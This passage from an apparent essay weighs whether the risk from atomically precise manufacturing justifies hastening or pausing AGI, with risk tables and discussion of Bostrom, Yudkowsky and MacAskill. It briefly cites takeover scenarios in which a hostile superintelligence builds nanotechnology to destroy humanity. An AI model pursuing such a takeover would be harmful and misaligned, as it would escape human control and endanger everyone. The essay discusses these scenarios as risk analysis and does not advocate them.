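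Superintelligence wouldn't prevent APM weapons from being developed. Bostrom predicted in a 2003 paper that a superintelligence would quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Whoever controlled the AI would therefore probably get APM first. That might be safer than an arms race between many countries, but it could also produce the unremovable world dictatorship that Phoenix and Treder feared. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on the AI being safe and controlled by responsible people. If AGI would remove only half the danger from APM, the benefit of hurrying would be half as large.

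### What a ten-year delay would add

Suppose that people delay AGI by ten years, that APM has a 0.084% chance of arriving in each of those years, as Snodin's estimate implies, and that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does arrive. To give the case for haste its best chance, suppose too that AGI would have removed the danger completely. Then:

chance that APM arrives during the delay = 1 − (1 − 0.00084)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84%

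added risk = 0.84% × 10% ≈ 0.08 percentage points

That is about one chance in 1,200. At ten times the yearly rate, the added risk is about 0.8 percentage points. The table gives the added risk, in percentage points, for other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of APM | 1% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.084% (Snodin's estimate) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.17% (doubled for CBN's results) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
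| 0.84% (ten times Snodin's) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Of the two inputs about nanotechnology, the yearly rate matters more. Even if APM were certain to cause a catastrophe, a ten-year delay would add only 0.84 points at Snodin's rate. The rate could be far higher if governments started spending billions, or close to zero for years because so many steps are missing. If the delay moves AGI from 2030 to 2040 and APM can't arrive before 2036, only the last four years count, and the added risk falls to about 0.03 points. If all of Snodin's 1.5% falls in those four years, the added risk rises to 0.15 points.

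But the decision depends most on how much safer AI would become in those ten years. Suppose AGI built today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Counting only the risks from AI and APM, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the AI risk below about 9.92%. If ten years of research cut the AI risk by a fifth, to 8%, the delay would remove 2 percentage points of risk, about 24 times the risk it added from APM. To cancel that out, APM would need roughly a 20% chance of arriving within the decade, or about 2.2% a year, which is 26 times Snodin's rate.

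However, a delay doesn't necessarily make AI safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If a delay would make AI more dangerous, it is a bad idea even if APM is impossible. Whether a delay would make AI safer or more dangerous, nanotechnology rarely determines if the delay is a good idea.

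### Cheaper computers

The old argument was also about computing power. In 2001 Yudkowsky pointed out that more computing power makes AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. With enough computing power, any good programmer might be able to create an AI, and with still more, someone might do so by accident. He added in his 2008 chapter that nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined.

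APM's effect on computing could matter more than the weapons. Suppose APM arrives during the ten-year delay and doesn't cause a catastrophe, but the abundant cheap computing it provides raises the risk from AI by 20 percentage points, an invented figure. At Snodin's rate, this would add about 0.15 points to the risk from the delay, nearly twice as much as the weapons add. Snodin also guessed, very tentatively, that the effect on computing would come before the effects on weapons.

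Cheap computers would be a particular problem for anyone trying to slow AI development. Limits on AI are easier to enforce while advanced chips come from a few enormous factories. If a desktop machine could print better chips and copies of itself, inspectors would have far more to look for.

However, AI has advanced a great deal since 2001 on ordinary chips. If AGI is only a few years off, there is little time for APM to speed its arrival. Computers built with APM would matter mainly if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it.

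### A pause just short of AGI

The slow history of APM is a poor guide to how fast it would advance if governments paused AI development just short of AGI but left existing systems in use. Throughout the pause, chemists and engineers would have AI research assistants far better than any that earlier researchers had.

In the invented example of 40 research rounds, AI that did nine tenths of the thinking would cut the total from 40 years to 13. Tripling the speed of research could more than triple the chance of APM within ten years, because a success that would have taken 30 years would take ten.

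The row for ten times Snodin's rate is therefore a reasonable guess for this kind of pause. At that rate, a two-year pause would add about 0.17 points of risk, a ten-year pause 0.8 points and a 50-year ban 3.4 points. The 50-year figure is the least reliable because nobody knows what the rate would be in 2070, but APM clearly matters much more for a ban lasting generations than for a pause of a year or two.

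Governments could reduce this risk without ending the pause. An agreement strong enough to stop companies from training new models could also forbid them from using existing models to design self-copying machinery. The rule would be difficult to apply to protein design, because the same software designs medicines. It would be easier to apply to the hard path, which needs unusual instruments and molecules that few laboratories make.

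### Who still cites nanotechnology

Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Its main argument does not involve nanotechnology. It mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and major war as ways the world might become more dangerous as AGI approaches. These dangers are reasons to keep any pause short, but Bostrom treats them largely as products of AI.

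His case for speed now rests mainly on ageing and disease. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. It assumes the average person has 40 years left, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The yearly chance of an APM catastrophe in the delay calculation is 0.0084%, about 300 times smaller.

Adding the risk from APM to Bostrom's basic timing model makes little difference to how long it is best to wait for AI. Suppose AI starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The optimal wait is then about nine and a half years. Including APM shortens it by ten days at Snodin's rate, or by about three months at ten times that rate.

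Nanotechnology would count for more in a calculation that gave most weight to the survival of humanity and its descendants, because everyday deaths would then matter much less than the few dangers that could end civilisation. In his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to include that analysis but left it for future work, "which might never get done". Even in that analysis, APM would be only one of several background dangers, and nuclear weapons and engineered diseases don't depend on the invention of a nanofactory.

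William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse still consider nanotechnology a danger, but they expect it to come from AI. Their *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines what happens if AI rapidly improves itself and speeds up the rest of science. It lists nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that could follow. Epoch AI similarly asks whether AIs could develop nanotechnology to take over the world. If APM arrives because of AI, getting AI sooner means getting APM sooner too, which is a reason to prepare for both and perhaps to slow down.

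In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted to accelerate safe AI so that it would arrive before other dangerous technologies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), however, he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

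This is consistent with his old argument, which was about safe AI, because he now thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who believes that could accept the 3.4 points from a 50-year ban, or ten times as much, and still want the ban. His writing now also uses nanotechnology as a reason to fear AI, instead of as a danger that AI could prevent. In *AGI Ruin*, a hostile superintelligence builds the nanofactory.

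### Whether to keep it in the argument

The best reason to keep giving nanotechnology some weight is that nobody knows the yearly rate. Snodin's estimate was a guess, and slow progress in a neglected field is weak evidence of how fast a well-funded one would move. CBN's carbon results are already one reason to raise the estimate.

*Superintelligence 27* offers a more exotic reason to take the dangers of waiting seriously. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation. Something seems to stop lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread across space, and part of that obstacle may lie in humanity's future. AI is a poor candidate for the obstacle, because an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread across space. Other dangers might therefore be larger than they look. But the obstacle could just as well lie in the past, for example in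 the origin of life, and the argument gives no special reason to suspect nanotechnology.

The same uncertainty also supports dropping nanotechnology from the argument, since the true rate could be far below Snodin's estimate as well as far above it, and APM may not be feasible at all. Hurrying AI would also bring APM closer, and it would protect people from APM only if the AI is safe, well controlled and able to police the world. Haste is also likely to affect the safety of AI much more than it affects the standalone risk of APM.

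The case for ignoring the risk from atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is stronger when deciding whether to speed up AI now than when considering whether to stop AI for decades, because even a low yearly risk adds up over that time. APM isn't a good reason for someone who already favours or opposes faster AI on other grounds to change their mind.

People who have studied the problem have asked for less drastic measures than a faster race to AGI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, rates work on APM as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It thinks at least two or three people should work full time on APM strategy, up from about one in 2022.

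### Watching APM directly

Governments could reduce the risk from APM directly, through monitoring and regulation. If these measures halved the chance that APM causes a catastrophe, from 10% to 5%, they would remove about 0.04 percentage points of risk over the ten-year delay, as much as bringing AGI forward by five years. They would also leave those five years for making AI safe.

Monitoring would be cheap at first, because only a few groups work on the hard path and they publish many of their results. A small team of chemists and engineers could watch for the steps still missing from CBN's work, especially machines that make their own components. 80,000 Hours lists the formation of commercial research companies as one warning sign. By that standard, the first sign appeared when CBN Nano Technologies was founded in 2017, but later signs would be much more significant.

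Rules could follow if those signs appeared. One could require nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, an idea of Drexler's. Another, from the Foresight Institute's guidelines, could require encrypting a self-copying machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that inspectors could check the encryption fairly easily, but that he saw no reliable way to check that an AI project had made its system safe. Encryption would help only against accidental mutations, though, not against someone who built a weapon on purpose.

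Yudkowsky's strongest objection to the direct approach is that it requires more people to cooperate. In his 2008 chapter, he points out that one well-funded group can speed up a technology it likes, while slowing down a dangerous technology takes a broad majority and stopping it completely may take everyone. Needing less cooperation is an advantage of speeding up AI, but it also means a group can do so recklessly, without the consent of the people it puts at risk. Monitoring a technology requires much less agreement than banning it, and a few governments could begin without a treaty.

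Monitoring APM carries some risk. Snodin warned that publicity, especially about military uses, could attract the money and interest that APM has so far lacked. Monitors would do better to work quietly and not publicize those uses.

Monitoring published research and inspecting labs would work least well against a secret government programme, which wouldn't publish its results or accept inspections. Speeding up AGI wouldn't reliably solve this problem, because the same government could use the better AI to finish its nanofactory sooner. Intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding the programme if they already knew which instruments, molecules and specialists it would need.
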